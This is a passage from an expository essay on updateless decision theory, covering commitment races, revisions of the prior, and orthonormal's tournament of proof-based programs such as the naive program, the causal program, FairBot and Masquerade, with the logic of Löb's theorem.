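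Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* suggested settling such questions by comparing proof lengths. If "the digit is even, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so the agent refuses", Omega should conclude that the agent would pay. One of them asked why an agent should lose out just because the digit was easy to work out, and nobody fully answered. Another pointed out that a fixed logical prior may be good advice for someone *writing* an AI, who can build her own ignorance into it. It is much stranger advice for the agent, which already has the proof.

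A commenter on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) proposes a compromise in which the agent updates on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still pays when Omega uses a real coin. It loses money if Omega uses a digit of pi, but the commenter doesn't expect that to happen often. Soto objects that the boundary between mathematical and empirical knowledge is unclear, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued, and that other agents may not give up the advantages of staying ignorant. In reply to the first objection, the commenter counts anything that arrives through a program's input as an observation and anything the program works out as a calculation. That seems clear enough for a program like S, but it means the agent would pay Omega after reading the digit off someone else's calculator and refuse after working it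 out itself.

### Races to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) uses a version in which one driver, Alice, gets 0 if she dares and the other swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare. The other driver can predict Alice and does whatever suits him best given her policy. He dares if her policy is to swerve when he dares, which gets her −1, but he swerves if her policy is to dare whatever he does, which gets her 0. So an agent that chooses its policy in advance and sticks to it does better here than one that reacts sensibly to what it sees.

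Committing to dare only works against a driver who reacts to the commitment. Let q be Alice's prior probability that the other driver will dare regardless. Daring is worth −10q to her and being willing to swerve is worth −1, so she should commit to daring whenever q is below 10%. Suppose both drivers are UDT agents with these payoffs, and each assigns a 5% probability to the other daring regardless. Each expects −0.5 from daring and −1 from being willing to swerve, so both commit to daring and both get −10. A driver who updated on seeing the other car come straight at her would have swerved and lost 1.

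Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that agents who choose purely by expected consequences can be driven to commit too soon, with disastrous results. "Soon" here refers to how little an agent has thought, not how little time has passed. If Alice thinks hard enough about the other driver to conclude that he is certain to dare, she has lost her chance to make him back down, and he may have foreseen that she would think it through. She therefore has some reason to commit before thinking about him at all.

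An agent that refuses to update may bind itself for good to a policy it spent very little time on. For example, two agents might each resolve, after a few minutes' thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the share given by the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains fairly. The other uses a different standard formula. When they meet years later, each makes a request it considers fair, and they fight because each counts the other's request as bullying.

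Yudkowsky thinks sane agents wouldn't get into this. If someone demands $6 of a $10 pot and will otherwise leave both players with nothing, he would agree with probability slightly below 5/6. The bully then expects a little less than $5, so asking for half would have been better. If the two players honestly disagree about what is fair, they lose the pot about one time in six, which is much better than war. But Dai replied that he didn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even informally, and Yudkowsky agreed there was a structural problem he couldn't solve either.

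Yudkowsky also argues, in reply to Soto, that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepts this, but says that the earlier self still has to decide which news the later one may act on. If Alice lets her choice depend on the other driver's, she avoids crashes but he can exploit her. Which is better depends on her prior, and agents with different priors may make incompatible choices. Soto doubts that greater intelligence would fix this, since the other players would be more intelligent too.

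*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is more hopeful about artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argues that agents which blindly commit to taking everything are either too stupid to matter or were built by something cleverer, which is the one to bargain with. But it grants that anyone who commits before looking at the others' commitments is playing a kind of Chicken, so its argument holds only if the cleverer parties handle that game well.

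### Revising the prior without updating

An agent's prior can leave out possibilities the agent never thought of. Macé and colleagues suppose that Alice has committed to daring without ever considering that a driver might be crazy and dare no matter what. Then the other car keeps coming. A "closed-minded" updateless agent carries on as planned, while an "open-minded" one asks what prior she would have needed at the start to account for crazy drivers, and switches to the policy that was best under that prior.

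This is still different from updating. Alice had expected any normal driver to swerve, so if she conditioned on what she saw, she would be almost sure that this one was crazy, and would swerve. The open-minded Alice instead reconsiders what probability she should have given crazy drivers at the start. If she decides on ½, daring is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. If she decides on 1/20, daring is worth −0.5, so she keeps going, and they crash if the driver really is crazy.

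Being open-minded also lets other people exploit Alice. A normal driver who knows that she would settle on ½ can dare just to make her think of crazy drivers. She then swerves and gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can both always avoid this kind of exploitation and always choose the best policy by the revised prior. They prefer to accept occasional exploitation. They don't say how Alice should arrive at ½ or 1/20, and they leave logical facts for later work, so their proposal handles careless early commitments better than the choice of prior.

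Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) tries to supply a rule. Demski is concerned with machines that have to learn what people want. Suppose such a machine thinks it equally likely that people value rainbows or that they value puppies. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The machine will soon find out which is true, and the policy of waiting to find out and then making what people want is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95. Making rainbows regardless is worth only 50, so here UDT behaves as if it had learned.

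Now suppose that, on either hypothesis, people care as much about what the machine would have made in the other case as about what it actually makes. Demski calls these "nosy neighbor" values. Always making rainbows is now worth ½ × 200 = 100, while making what people want is still worth 95. A UDT machine therefore makes only rainbows, even after it becomes certain that people want puppies.

Demski proposes treating the choice as a bargain between the hypotheses, where the fallback is whatever an updating agent would do. The machine picks the policy with the largest *product* of gains over that fallback, with one factor for each hypothesis, so it can't raise the product by sacrificing one of them. Making only rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis with 0 instead of 90, so the machine won't do it. One commenter replies that if people don't care which world they are in, making only rainbows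 is the right answer, because rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees if the even odds describe what people want, but not if they describe uncertainty about what people want.

For Nesov's coin, the rule's answer depends on how the agent divides up its prior. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under one and loses $100 under the other. The product is negative, so the agent refuses. If "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis, paying gains $4,950 and the agent pays. In the symmetrical version of the puzzle, where payers end up $9,900 ahead either way, the agent pays under both divisions. That fits most people's sense that the symmetrical case is easier to accept, but someone still has to decide what counts as one hypothesis, and the result now depends on that decision much as it previously depended on the choice of prior. Demski also admits that the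 method stalls when two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, because any gain under one is a loss under the other. With a broad enough set of hypotheses, there may be no improvement on the fallback.

### Dai's doubts

By 2023 Dai was "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* he recalls that UDT looked like a clear advance at first, because it seemed to deal with Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, cooperation between twins and self-locating beliefs all at once. Nobody knew then that the problems it raised would stay open for so long.

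Dai's list of those problems includes logical updatelessness and commitment races, as well as several that have little to do with the prior. People seem to care about themselves in particular, whereas UDT's utility function ranks whole worlds without singling out the agent. The agent S can read its own source code, so it can treat the link between its choices and other agents' as a mathematical question. People cannot, and it is unclear what they should do instead. Dai also doubts that UDT is entitled to turn disputes about self-locating probability, such as Sleeping Beauty, into differences of preference without explaining where those preferences come from.

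Another item on the list concerns a CDT agent among UDT agents. Suppose that 90% of a population follows UDT and 10% follows CDT, nobody can tell which is which, and they meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects). The UDT agents cooperate, since most of their partners will do as they do, and average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so they have no wish to become more like the UDT agents. Dai asks on what basis one can then call UDT an improvement. A commenter thinks the problem is not specific to UDT, because an agent always benefits when others wrongly believe that its choices are correlated with theirs.

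Kosoy is more confident. She believes that progress on learning agents since then has supported the intuition behind UDT and many of its verdicts, even if none of the old formal versions is right. In her summary of Dai's view, the theory had reached a dead end and might have been a wrong turn entirely. Dai said this was a bit stronger than he would put it, "but basically yes". By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and moved to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical problems get solved.

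## The tournament, the naive program and the causal program

The verdicts so far have come from working out by hand what each theory's followers would do in a thought experiment. People can therefore dispute whether a theory recommends what its critics say it does, as defenders of EDT do over the smoking lesion. In 2012 orthonormal tried to reduce the scope for such disputes by writing the theories as programs and entering them in an imaginary tournament.

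### Five requirements

In the primer *Decision Theories*, orthonormal lists in advance what a better theory than CDT would have to do. The list uses the concept of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies, one for each player, in which neither player would gain by switching alone.

1. It should be at least as easy to formalise as CDT.
2. Its answers should be at least as good as CDT's. It should always be right in one-player games. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, it should do at least as well as a Nash equilibrium if the other player is willing and able to do the same.
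3. In the prisoner's dilemma, it should achieve mutual cooperation with some agents that would end up in mutual defection with a CDT agent. It should never cooperate with a partner who defects, and arguably it should defect against one who cooperates regardless.
4. It should one-box in Newcomb's problem.
5. It should be reasonably simple and not a collection of special rules.

The fourth requirement assumes what two-boxers deny, so meeting it isn't evidence against them. For UDT, it matters more that nothing on the list resembles counterfactual mugging. A theory that updates on everything it sees could meet all five requirements, and orthonormal thought TDT, UDT and ambient decision theory all seemed to meet them.

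EDT isn't among the candidates. orthonormal found it hard to formalise, and *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes a difficulty that helps explain why. A program that can analyse its own code may become certain that it won't do some act. The act then has probability zero, so probabilities conditional on it are undefined and EDT can't assign it a value.

The primer's account of CDT also has a gap. It distinguishes CDT from the newer theories by CDT's assumption that an agent's decision is independent of other agents' simultaneous decisions. A commenter correctly objected that CDT and EDT disagree even when no other agent is involved, as in the smoking lesion. The tournament doesn't fill this gap, because it has no way to represent anything like the lesion.

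### The rules

In *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part I*, each contestant submits a program, X, which plays a series of games against other programs. In each game, X and its opponent Y separately choose an output. Some opponents come from programmers who want to win prizes. Others are there to test X, such as a program that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, or Newcomb's predictor. Each rule removes something that complicates ordinary decisions:

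| Rule | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Each program can read the source code of both players and of the game. | Doubts about whether the agent's perception and memory are accurate |
| The two outputs alone determine the expected payoffs. | Hidden causes, such as the smoking lesion |
| Programs carry no memory between rounds and can't change their own code. | Reputation, revenge and self-binding |
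| X may meet exact copies of itself and can't tell whether it is the original, but its programmer gets nothing for the copies' winnings. | Generosity towards a copy for the copy's sake |
| There are more than enough prizes. | Any reason to make other contestants lose |
| The tournament has enough rounds for luck to even out. | Risk aversion |

Because of the rules on memory and copies, a program can't benefit from cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma through its reputation or by helping a copy of itself. If X does better by cooperating, it must be because of how Y responds to X's code.

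Reading an opponent's code has parallels in politics. orthonormal compares it to the Cold War, when each side had spies in the other's government. A commenter on the second part, who had worked on climate policy, suggested treating national laws as programs. Each of two parliaments would pass a binding law that sets its own country's emissions cuts according to what the other country agrees to do.

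Another commenter thought the tournament was badly posed, since no program can be best against every opponent. Any supposedly correct program D does worse than every other program against opponents that defect against D and cooperate with everyone else. orthonormal answers that such an opponent isn't trying to maximise its own payoffs, so the problem isn't fair. The analysis assumes throughout that both programs are real attempts to do well by the listed payoffs.

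The commenter proposed assigning probabilities to all the programs one might meet and submitting the program that does best on average against them. This is close to what an agent following UDT would do, and it has the same difficulty, which is that someone has to choose the probabilities.

orthonormal uses a different standard. Each new program should do better than the last in some games without doing worse in others. A footnote makes an exception for UDT, which accepts worse results in some rounds for a better average. A program that pays Omega after tails loses $100 in that round, so this standard can't show that it is an improvement.

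### The part left unspecified

The analysis is "semi-formal" because orthonormal describes the programs almost explicitly but leaves one component unspecified, the inference module that every program uses to deduce facts about the other programs and the game. When X queries the module about a statement, it returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and it never returns a wrong answer. An automated theorem prover with a time limit would qualify.

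Rock, paper, scissors shows why X needs a way to predict Y's move from Y's code. If X plays each move a third of the time, which is the Nash equilibrium strategy, no opponent can beat it on average. But if Y's code always plays rock, X should work this out and play paper.

The module has to be able to reply "unknown" because no program can correctly predict the output of every other program. Any program claimed to do so will fail on a modified version of itself that does the opposite of whatever the original predicts. Two players trying to predict each other may have the same problem, though a commenter pointed out that this depends on the game. In rock, paper, scissors, each player benefits from being unpredictable, whereas two programs that can gain by cooperating benefit from being easy to analyse.

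Some commenters asked why X can't run Y's code and see what it does. If Y does the same, X simulates Y simulating X, and neither finishes. Proofs can avoid this because they can show what a program does without running it, as when a programmer proves that a sorting method puts every list in order.

The inference module has a narrower job than the "mathematical intuition" in Dai's UDT, since it only has to avoid error. orthonormal attributes the differences between the programs' decisions to how they use the module, not to the quality of the modules. The naive program shows that a module can make no errors and still lead X to a terrible choice.

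### The naive program

Naive decision theory is the most obvious way to use the module:

1. For each possible output, look for a proof of a statement of the form "if X gives this output, the payoff is u".
2. If the search succeeds for every output, give the one with the largest u.
3. If it fails for any output, play a Nash equilibrium strategy.

This seems safe because the worst case appears to be the equilibrium strategy. The program isn't a straw man, because it closely resembles the agent Slepnev described in 2010, and orthonormal says it was an early candidate for UDT.

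Consider a game with no opponent that pays $1 for output a and $10 for output b. X should prove "if X outputs a, the payoff is $1" and "if X outputs b, the payoff is $10", and then output b. But the following sequence is just as consistent:

1. X proves "X outputs a".
2. X proves "if X outputs a, the payoff is $1".
3. X proves "if X outputs b, the payoff is $0".
4. X compares $1 with $0 and outputs a.

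The third line is true even though the game pays $10 for b. In formal logic, "if P, then Q" means "either P is false or Q is true". X has already proved that it outputs a, so "X outputs b" is false. "If X outputs b, the payoff is $0" is therefore true, and it would be equally true with $7 in place of $0. Such statements, which orthonormal calls spurious counterfactuals, follow logically but give X no information about what it would get by choosing b.

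It is stranger that X can prove what it will output before it has chosen. Benson-Tilsen derives this step by step for a game with prizes of 5 and 10, which is why the difficulty is also known as the 5-and-10 problem. With orthonormal's prizes, the argument runs:

- Suppose there is a proof that X outputs a.
- Then there is also a proof that X doesn't output b, and so a proof of "if X outputs b, the payoff is $0".
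- If X finds that proof before the one with $10 in it, it compares $1 with $0 and outputs a.

This shows that if there is a proof that X outputs a, then X does output a. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this conditional can also prove outright that X outputs a, so the proof supposed in the first step does exist.

The third step also assumes, as Benson-Tilsen points out, that X can prove enough about the order of its own search to show that it would find the $0 statement first. Without this assumption, the same argument would also prove that X outputs b, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. So a naive program may fail in this way, but it doesn't have to.

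Any payoff X proves for the output it actually gives is correct, because the module proves no falsehoods and a true conditional with a true first half must have a true second half. A spurious statement also can't make the rejected output look better than the chosen one. If X had proved "if X outputs b, the payoff is $1 million", it would have output b and received $10, and the module would have proved something false. The error always makes a better option look worthless.

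In a tournament, a programmer who had read X's code in advance could exploit this by writing a Y that led X to spurious conclusions about every output except the one that suited Y. When Part I appeared, orthonormal presented this as speculation. Nesov doubted it because he didn't see how anyone could make the spurious proofs come before the natural ones.

### Three patches

Forbidding X to use statements about its own output as steps in a proof would not reliably prevent the spurious counterfactuals, because statements about programs can also be encoded as statements about numbers. X might prove a fact of arithmetic that encodes "X outputs a", and the spurious counterfactuals would follow without X detecting the encoding. There are too many possible encodings for the module to detect them all, and orthonormal says this limit is provable.

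A more natural thought is that genuine counterfactuals have simpler proofs, so X should find them first. On the day after Part I appeared, cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, gave an example where this fails. (cousin_it is Slepnev's username, and he credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs were a problem for UDT.) The game pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. A separate program searches for proofs and hands what it finds to the agent, which checks that the proof is valid before acting on it. But the searcher looks for a proof of only one statement:

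"If the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 5, and if it doesn't, the payoff is at most 5."

If the searcher finds a proof, the agent takes action 1. The statement is then true. Its first half holds because the game pays 5 for action 1, and its second half is vacuously true because its condition isn't met. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The searcher finds the proof, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10. Nesov remarked in the comments that the searcher differs from an ordinary one only in ignoring the natural proofs.

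This could also happen by accident. Suppose the game performs a long calculation before paying 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best has to cover the whole calculation, but the spurious proof for action 1 can skip it, since it concerns a branch the agent never reaches. A module that starts with whichever action seems likely to have a short proof may therefore find the spurious one first.

Part I also credits a commenter called gRR with showing that malicious code in the game can fool a naive program whose own module is sound. In a version that gRR posted under cousin_it's example, the agent goes through proofs in order of length. The game searches for a proof that the agent takes action 1. If it finds one, it pays 5 for action 1 and nothing for anything else, and if it finds none, it pays 10 for action 2. An agent that took action 2 would get 10, because a sound search would never have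 found a proof that the agent takes action 1. gRR argues that the agent takes action 1 anyway. This example is less secure than the first, because cousin_it asked about a step that doesn't seem to follow from gRR's definitions and the thread contains no answer.

Scott Garrabrant later made an informal conjecture about using proof length to identify genuine counterfactuals, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against it. In the example, action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they aren't, and the agent takes it only if those axioms prove that it pays 10. Nearly all mathematicians think the axioms are consistent, so action 1 should pay 10. But if the agent takes action 1, the axioms prove that it pays 10, and so prove their own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness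 theorem, only inconsistent axioms can do that, so there is a fairly direct proof that the agent gets 0 if it takes action 1. Unlike the proof in the $1 and $10 game, this one doesn't start by showing that the agent takes the other action.

The last patch has X look for proofs of "if X gives this output, Y gives that one", and then read the payoff from a table. This protects X from exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating with a defector is worth 0 and defecting is worth at least 1 whatever Y does, so no conclusion about Y could lead X to let itself be exploited. But X now depends on someone giving it a correct table. It can also still lose in Newcomb's problem. If X takes both boxes, "if X one-boxes, the predictor leaves the box empty" is vacuously true, as before. X may prove it, value one-boxing at $0, and take both boxes for $1,000. In the same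 way, it could defect against its own copy.

(By 2011, Nesov had proposed a different cure, in which an agent immediately takes any action that it can prove it won't take.)

### The causal program

orthonormal (2012), in *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part II*, avoids the problem by having X rely on facts that hold whatever X outputs. The game's code contains places where it uses the output of X and the output of Y. X replaces these with fixed values and works out the payoff.

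In the $1 and $10 game, X puts b where its own output would go. The code then pays $10 if b equals b, so the result is $10. This calculation no longer mentions X, so it would give the same result even if X output a. By contrast, "if X outputs b, the payoff is $0" is true only when X doesn't output b. X calculates $1 for a and $10 for b, so it outputs b.

With an opponent, the program works as follows:

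1. Substitute every pair of outputs into the game's code to get the full table of payoffs.
2. Try to deduce what Y will output.
3. If this succeeds, give the output that pays X most against Y's output.
4. If it fails, play a default Nash equilibrium strategy.

Some circularity remains, because Y may base its output on X's code, but it is harmless in the third step. If X deduces that Y defects, then Y does defect, and X compares its own options with that fact held fixed. This is the causal formula in another form. The program therefore defects in the prisoner's dilemma even against an exact copy of itself, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would each get if both cooperated.

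orthonormal claims that nobody can exploit this program, in the following sense. Take the Nash equilibrium that is worst for X. Either X gets at least as much as it would there, or Y gets no more than it would there. That is too strong, as a small game shows (X's payoff comes first):

| | Y plays left | Y plays right |
|---|---|---|
| X plays up | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| X plays down | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |

Left is better for Y whatever X does, and X's best reply to left is up, so the only equilibrium gives each of them 2. Suppose instead that Y's entire code is "play right". X deduces this and plays down, since 1 is better than 0, which leaves X with 1 and Y with 3. Y's programmer gains by committing to a move that looks bad, much as a driver in Chicken can gain by committing to dare.

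A footnote in Part II describes a variant that resists this by departing from its default equilibrium strategy only if doing so would give it more than the equilibrium would. In the game above, it keeps playing up, so a Y that always plays right gets 1 instead of 2 and has no incentive to do so. The claim holds for this variant if X's default equilibrium is the baseline. But if Y plays right out of stupidity, X gets 0 when it could have had 1, and orthonormal points out the same drawback in another game. So even among causal programs, which one does best depends on the opponents.

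### Newcomb's problem as a game

To include Newcomb's problem, orthonormal makes the predictor an ordinary opponent, P, whose payoffs reward it for matching X's choice. With the usual prizes, and 1 point to P for a match, the table is:

| | P fills the box | P leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| X one-boxes | $1,000,000 and 1 point | $0 and 0 points |
| X two-boxes | $1,001,000 and 0 points | $1,000 and 1 point |

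P reads X's code and tries to deduce what X will do. It fills the box if it can prove that X one-boxes, and otherwise leaves the box empty.

The causal program, X, two-boxes whatever its module deduces. If X can deduce P's output, it two-boxes for the extra $1,000. If it can't, it plays the only Nash equilibrium, in which X two-boxes and P leaves the box empty. P never has a valid proof that X one-boxes, so X gets $1,000.

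Unlike the predictor who is right 99% of the time, this P never fills the box for a two-boxer, because its module proves no falsehoods. But it may leave the box empty for a one-boxer whose code is too complicated to analyse. A program likely to meet P therefore benefits, as orthonormal notes, if its one-boxing is easy to deduce. Two programs that both one-box could receive different amounts, so the tournament version doesn't always meet the一standard by which orthonormal's primer defends Newcomb's problem as fair, that only the predicted action matters and not the process that led to it.

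### An exception for copies

The obvious way to improve the causal program is to add a rule that X cooperates if the game is a prisoner's dilemma and Y's code is identical to X's. orthonormal calls such programs CliqueBots, because they cooperate only with copies of themselves. Two copies now get 2 each instead of 1, and neither risks exploitation, since programs with the same code must make the same choice.

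Extending the rule to opponents whose code is different but equivalent takes some care. If X cooperates whenever it can prove that its output will match Y's, it may cooperate with a program that always cooperates. X's cooperation would make the outputs match, so the proof could be another self-fulfilling prophecy, and X would get 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting.

CliqueBots meet the first three of orthonormal's requirements, and another rule could make them one-box. But they fail the fifth, because each rule handles one problem and doesn't tell a programmer what to do about the next, such as a game with three players. They also miss chances to cooperate. According to orthonormal, several different improvements on the causal program cooperate with one another, but a CliqueBot can't cooperate with any of them.

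The timeless program replaces X's output in the game's code and also replaces the code that Y reads. It then computes what Y would do against a simpler program.

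## The timeless program and the missing updateless one

orthonormal builds the timeless program in stages in Part III of the analysis, *Formalizing Timeless Decision Theory* (2012). Each version works out how Y would treat some simpler programs, and then imitates whichever of them does best.

### Copying the best constant program

The first draft considers only programs that give the same output every time:

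1. For each output X could give, take the program that always gives it.
2. Deduce what Y does when it reads that program's code, and look up the resulting payoff.
3. Give the output of the program with the highest payoff.

In Part III, Newcomb's opaque box holds 100 or nothing and the transparent box holds 1. The predictor, P, can easily analyse a program that always one-boxes, so it puts 100 in the opaque box and the program gets 100. P leaves the opaque box empty for a program that always two-boxes, and that program gets 1. X therefore one-boxes, and if P can work out from X's code that it will, X gets 100 too.

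Spurious counterfactuals don't arise here. A program that always one-boxes does one-box, so a conditional about how P treats it can't be true merely because its antecedent is false.

But this draft defects against its own copy in the prisoner's dilemma. It defects against a program that always cooperates, to get 3 instead of 2, and against one that always defects, to get 1 instead of 0. When two copies meet, each deduces that the other would defect against both constant programs. It concludes that cooperating would get it 0 and defecting 1, so both defect.

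The draft can also one-box and get nothing. X is more complicated than the constant programs, so P may be able to analyse them but not X. In that case, X would still calculate that constant one-boxing earns 100 and copy it, but P would leave the box empty.

An opponent could exploit the same weakness. Suppose Y cooperates only with the program that always cooperates. X calculates that constant cooperation earns 2 and constant defection earns 1, so it cooperates. Because X is a different program, Y defects against it and gets 3, leaving X with 0.

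### Checking how Y treats X

orthonormal's next draft adds a "sanity check". Having found the best constant program, X tries to deduce what Y does when it reads X's own code. X goes ahead only if it can show that it will get at least as much as the program it is copying, and otherwise plays its default Nash equilibrium strategy. It now defects against the Y that cooperates only with constant cooperators. If P can't analyse X's code, X two-boxes and gets 1 instead of 0.

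orthonormal says that nobody can exploit this draft, in the same sense as the causal program. The counterexample from the previous section applies here too, because a Y that always plays right does so whatever code it reads.

The check doesn't help two copies cooperate. Neither copy cooperates with a constant program, so neither finds a cooperative program worth copying.

### Copying a program that responds

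The final version therefore also considers programs that respond to Y. Let f be a function that assigns one of X's outputs to each of Y's outputs. For each f there is a simple program that tries to deduce Y's output against it and gives the output that f assigns to Y's. If X has n possible outputs and Y has m, there are nᵐ such functions. X finds out how each of these programs would do against Y, selects the best, runs the sanity check, and does what the selected program does.

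In the prisoner's dilemma there are four functions. If Y is another copy of the timeless program, they fare as follows:

| Program X might copy | What Y does against it | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defects | 0 |
| Always defects | Defects | 1 |
| Does what it deduces Y will do, and defects if it can't tell | Cooperates | 2 |
| Does the opposite of what it deduces | Defects | 0 or 1 |

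orthonormal later named the program in the third row FairBot. Y cooperates with it for the same reason that it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem: FairBot, like P, rewards a program only when it can prove that the program will do its part. The program in the last row cooperates with anyone it expects to defect, so Y defects. The best payoff is 2, and X selects FairBot. If the sanity check succeeds, X cooperates.

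Newcomb's problem also has four functions. None of the corresponding programs can get 101, because P never fills the box for a two-boxer, so the best available payoff is 100, which only one-boxers get.

orthonormal describes each function as a deal that X might offer Y: if I can deduce that you will do this, I'll do that. X looks for the deal it likes best among those Y would accept, and the sanity check confirms that Y has accepted. The programs send no messages, though one commenter objected that handing over your complete source code is a great deal of communication.

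X also cooperates only if it gets the best deal it can find. Suppose Y would always cooperate if that were the only way to get X to cooperate, but cooperates with probability 99% against a more accommodating partner. If X accepted this, it would get 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 on average. But X has found that a firmer program would get 2, so the check fails and X defects. If Y defects in response, each gets 1, because X rejected a deal worth 0.02 less than the best one. Two timeless programs that prefer different deals can fail to agree in the same way, even if each would have accepted the other's preferred deal from a simpler program.

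### Löb's theorem and mutual cooperation

When two timeless programs meet, each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. This looks circular, and it isn't obvious that either will find a proof.

Löb's theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Write □S for "the system contains a proof of S", and ⊢ for "the system proves". The theorem is:

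If ⊢ □S → S, then ⊢ S.

In words, if a system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can prove S itself. A sound system can't prove that conditional for every S, even though everything it proves is true. If S is "0 = 1", for example, the conditional amounts to a statement that the system is consistent, which by Gödel's theorem it can't prove unless it is inconsistent.

Let A stand for "X cooperates" and B for "Y cooperates". Suppose each program has selected FairBot, and the system can prove that they have. It can then also prove □B → A and □A → B, because each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does. The argument, in a form that Benja Fallenstein later gave in a comment, runs:

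1. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate, □(A and B).
2. Then there is a proof of each half, □A and □B.
3. Since □B → A and □A → B, both programs do cooperate.
4. The system can carry out these steps itself, so ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ (A and B).

The system proves no falsehoods, so both programs cooperate. In the $1 and $10 game, the same theorem led the naive program to take the smaller prize.

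The same argument doesn't show that both defect. A program defects only if it fails to find a proof of the other's cooperation. To get from "there is a proof that both defect" to "both defect", the system would have to rule out a proof of cooperation, which again requires it to prove its own consistency.

### A gap, and a more serious flaw

Part III gives the argument in terms of the two sanity checks, but a commenter noticed a missing step. If there is a proof that Y treats X as it treats FairBot, X cooperates. X then does treat Y well, but Y needs a proof of this before it will cooperate. The missing step is that a system that proves a statement can also prove that it has done so, by checking the proof (□S → □□S). Y's inference module can therefore prove that X will find the proof about Y and cooperate.

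Nesov raised a practical difficulty, which orthonormal added as a footnote. Even if a proof exists, a real program may stop looking before it finds it. Nesov gives three ways round this, each with a cost:

- An oracle could tell the programs whether a proof exists, but the players would no longer be ordinary programs.
- Someone could work out how long the shortest proof is and write the code to search at least that far.
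- The programs could keep searching forever, but then they would never act when no proof exists.

Part III now opens with a warning from orthonormal that its main result, as written, is flawed. The flaw is the assumption that each program has selected FairBot and that the other can prove it.

A simpler case is X against FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that X will, so it has to prove that X will select a cooperative program to copy. X would select a different program if one could score 3 by defecting while FairBot cooperated. No program can do this, because FairBot would first have to prove that the program cooperates, which is false. But FairBot can't use this argument, because it assumes that FairBot's own proof system is consistent.

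FairBot could prove what X does if it searched for much longer proofs than X. But X also has to cooperate with a copy of itself, which can't search further than X does. Next, orthonormal tried giving X fewer programs to imitate. To play the prisoner's dilemma well, X needs at least FairBot and DefectBot, the program that always defects. But FairBot can't even prove that it defects against DefectBot. It can prove that DefectBot defects, but it can't rule out also finding a proof that DefectBot cooperates.

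After discussing the program with other researchers over the summer of 2012, orthonormal announced that the approach had failed. The repair came soon afterwards.

### The repaired program

orthonormal called the repaired program Masquerade, because it tries on other programs like masks. It has only two masks, DefectBot and FairBot, which leaves out the program that does the opposite of what it deduces. That program had caused trouble because nobody can work out how it plays against FairBot without a stronger proof system than either of them uses.

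FairBot also changes, and now searches through the formal systems PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on, where each system after PA adds an axiom stating that the previous one is consistent. In each system, FairBot looks first for a proof that its opponent cooperates and then for a proof that its opponent defects. As soon as it finds either proof, it makes the same move as its opponent. Looking for cooperation first ensures that two FairBots cooperate.

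This removes the obstacle with DefectBot. In PA, FairBot finds a proof that DefectBot defects, stops, and defects. PA can't rule out that FairBot found a proof of cooperation first, but PA+1 can, because it has the consistency of PA as an axiom. Masquerade can therefore learn what FairBot does by moving to a slightly stronger system. orthonormal proves the results in the following systems:

| Result | System |
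|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with itself | PA |
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | PA+1 |
| Masquerade defects against DefectBot | PA+3 |
| Masquerade and FairBot cooperate | PA+3 |
| Two copies of Masquerade cooperate | PA+4 |

The proof for Masquerade and FairBot also had a gap. It assumed that if PA+3 proves Masquerade cooperates, FairBot cooperates too, but FairBot might already have found a proof in a weaker system that Masquerade defects. Fallenstein fixed this by arguing within PA+3. If FairBot had found such a proof, Masquerade would really defect. Masquerade cooperates whenever PA+3 proves that FairBot does, so PA+3 could not prove that FairBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so PA+3 would have to be consistent. But by assumption it would also have proved both that Masquerade cooperates and that it defects, contradicting this.

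A commenter also pointed out that the argument from Löb's theorem can fail for programs that search only up to a fixed proof length, since they may reach that limit just before finding the proofs they need. orthonormal intended to write a version with explicit limits. The posted proofs are about programs with access to an oracle.

Masquerade copies a mask only if doing so would earn more than mutual defection. In other games, the same rule would protect it from the Y that always plays right. But the proofs cover only the prisoner's dilemma, so they don't establish Part III's broader claim that the timeless program beats the causal one on fair problems. Orthonormal left the general version for later.

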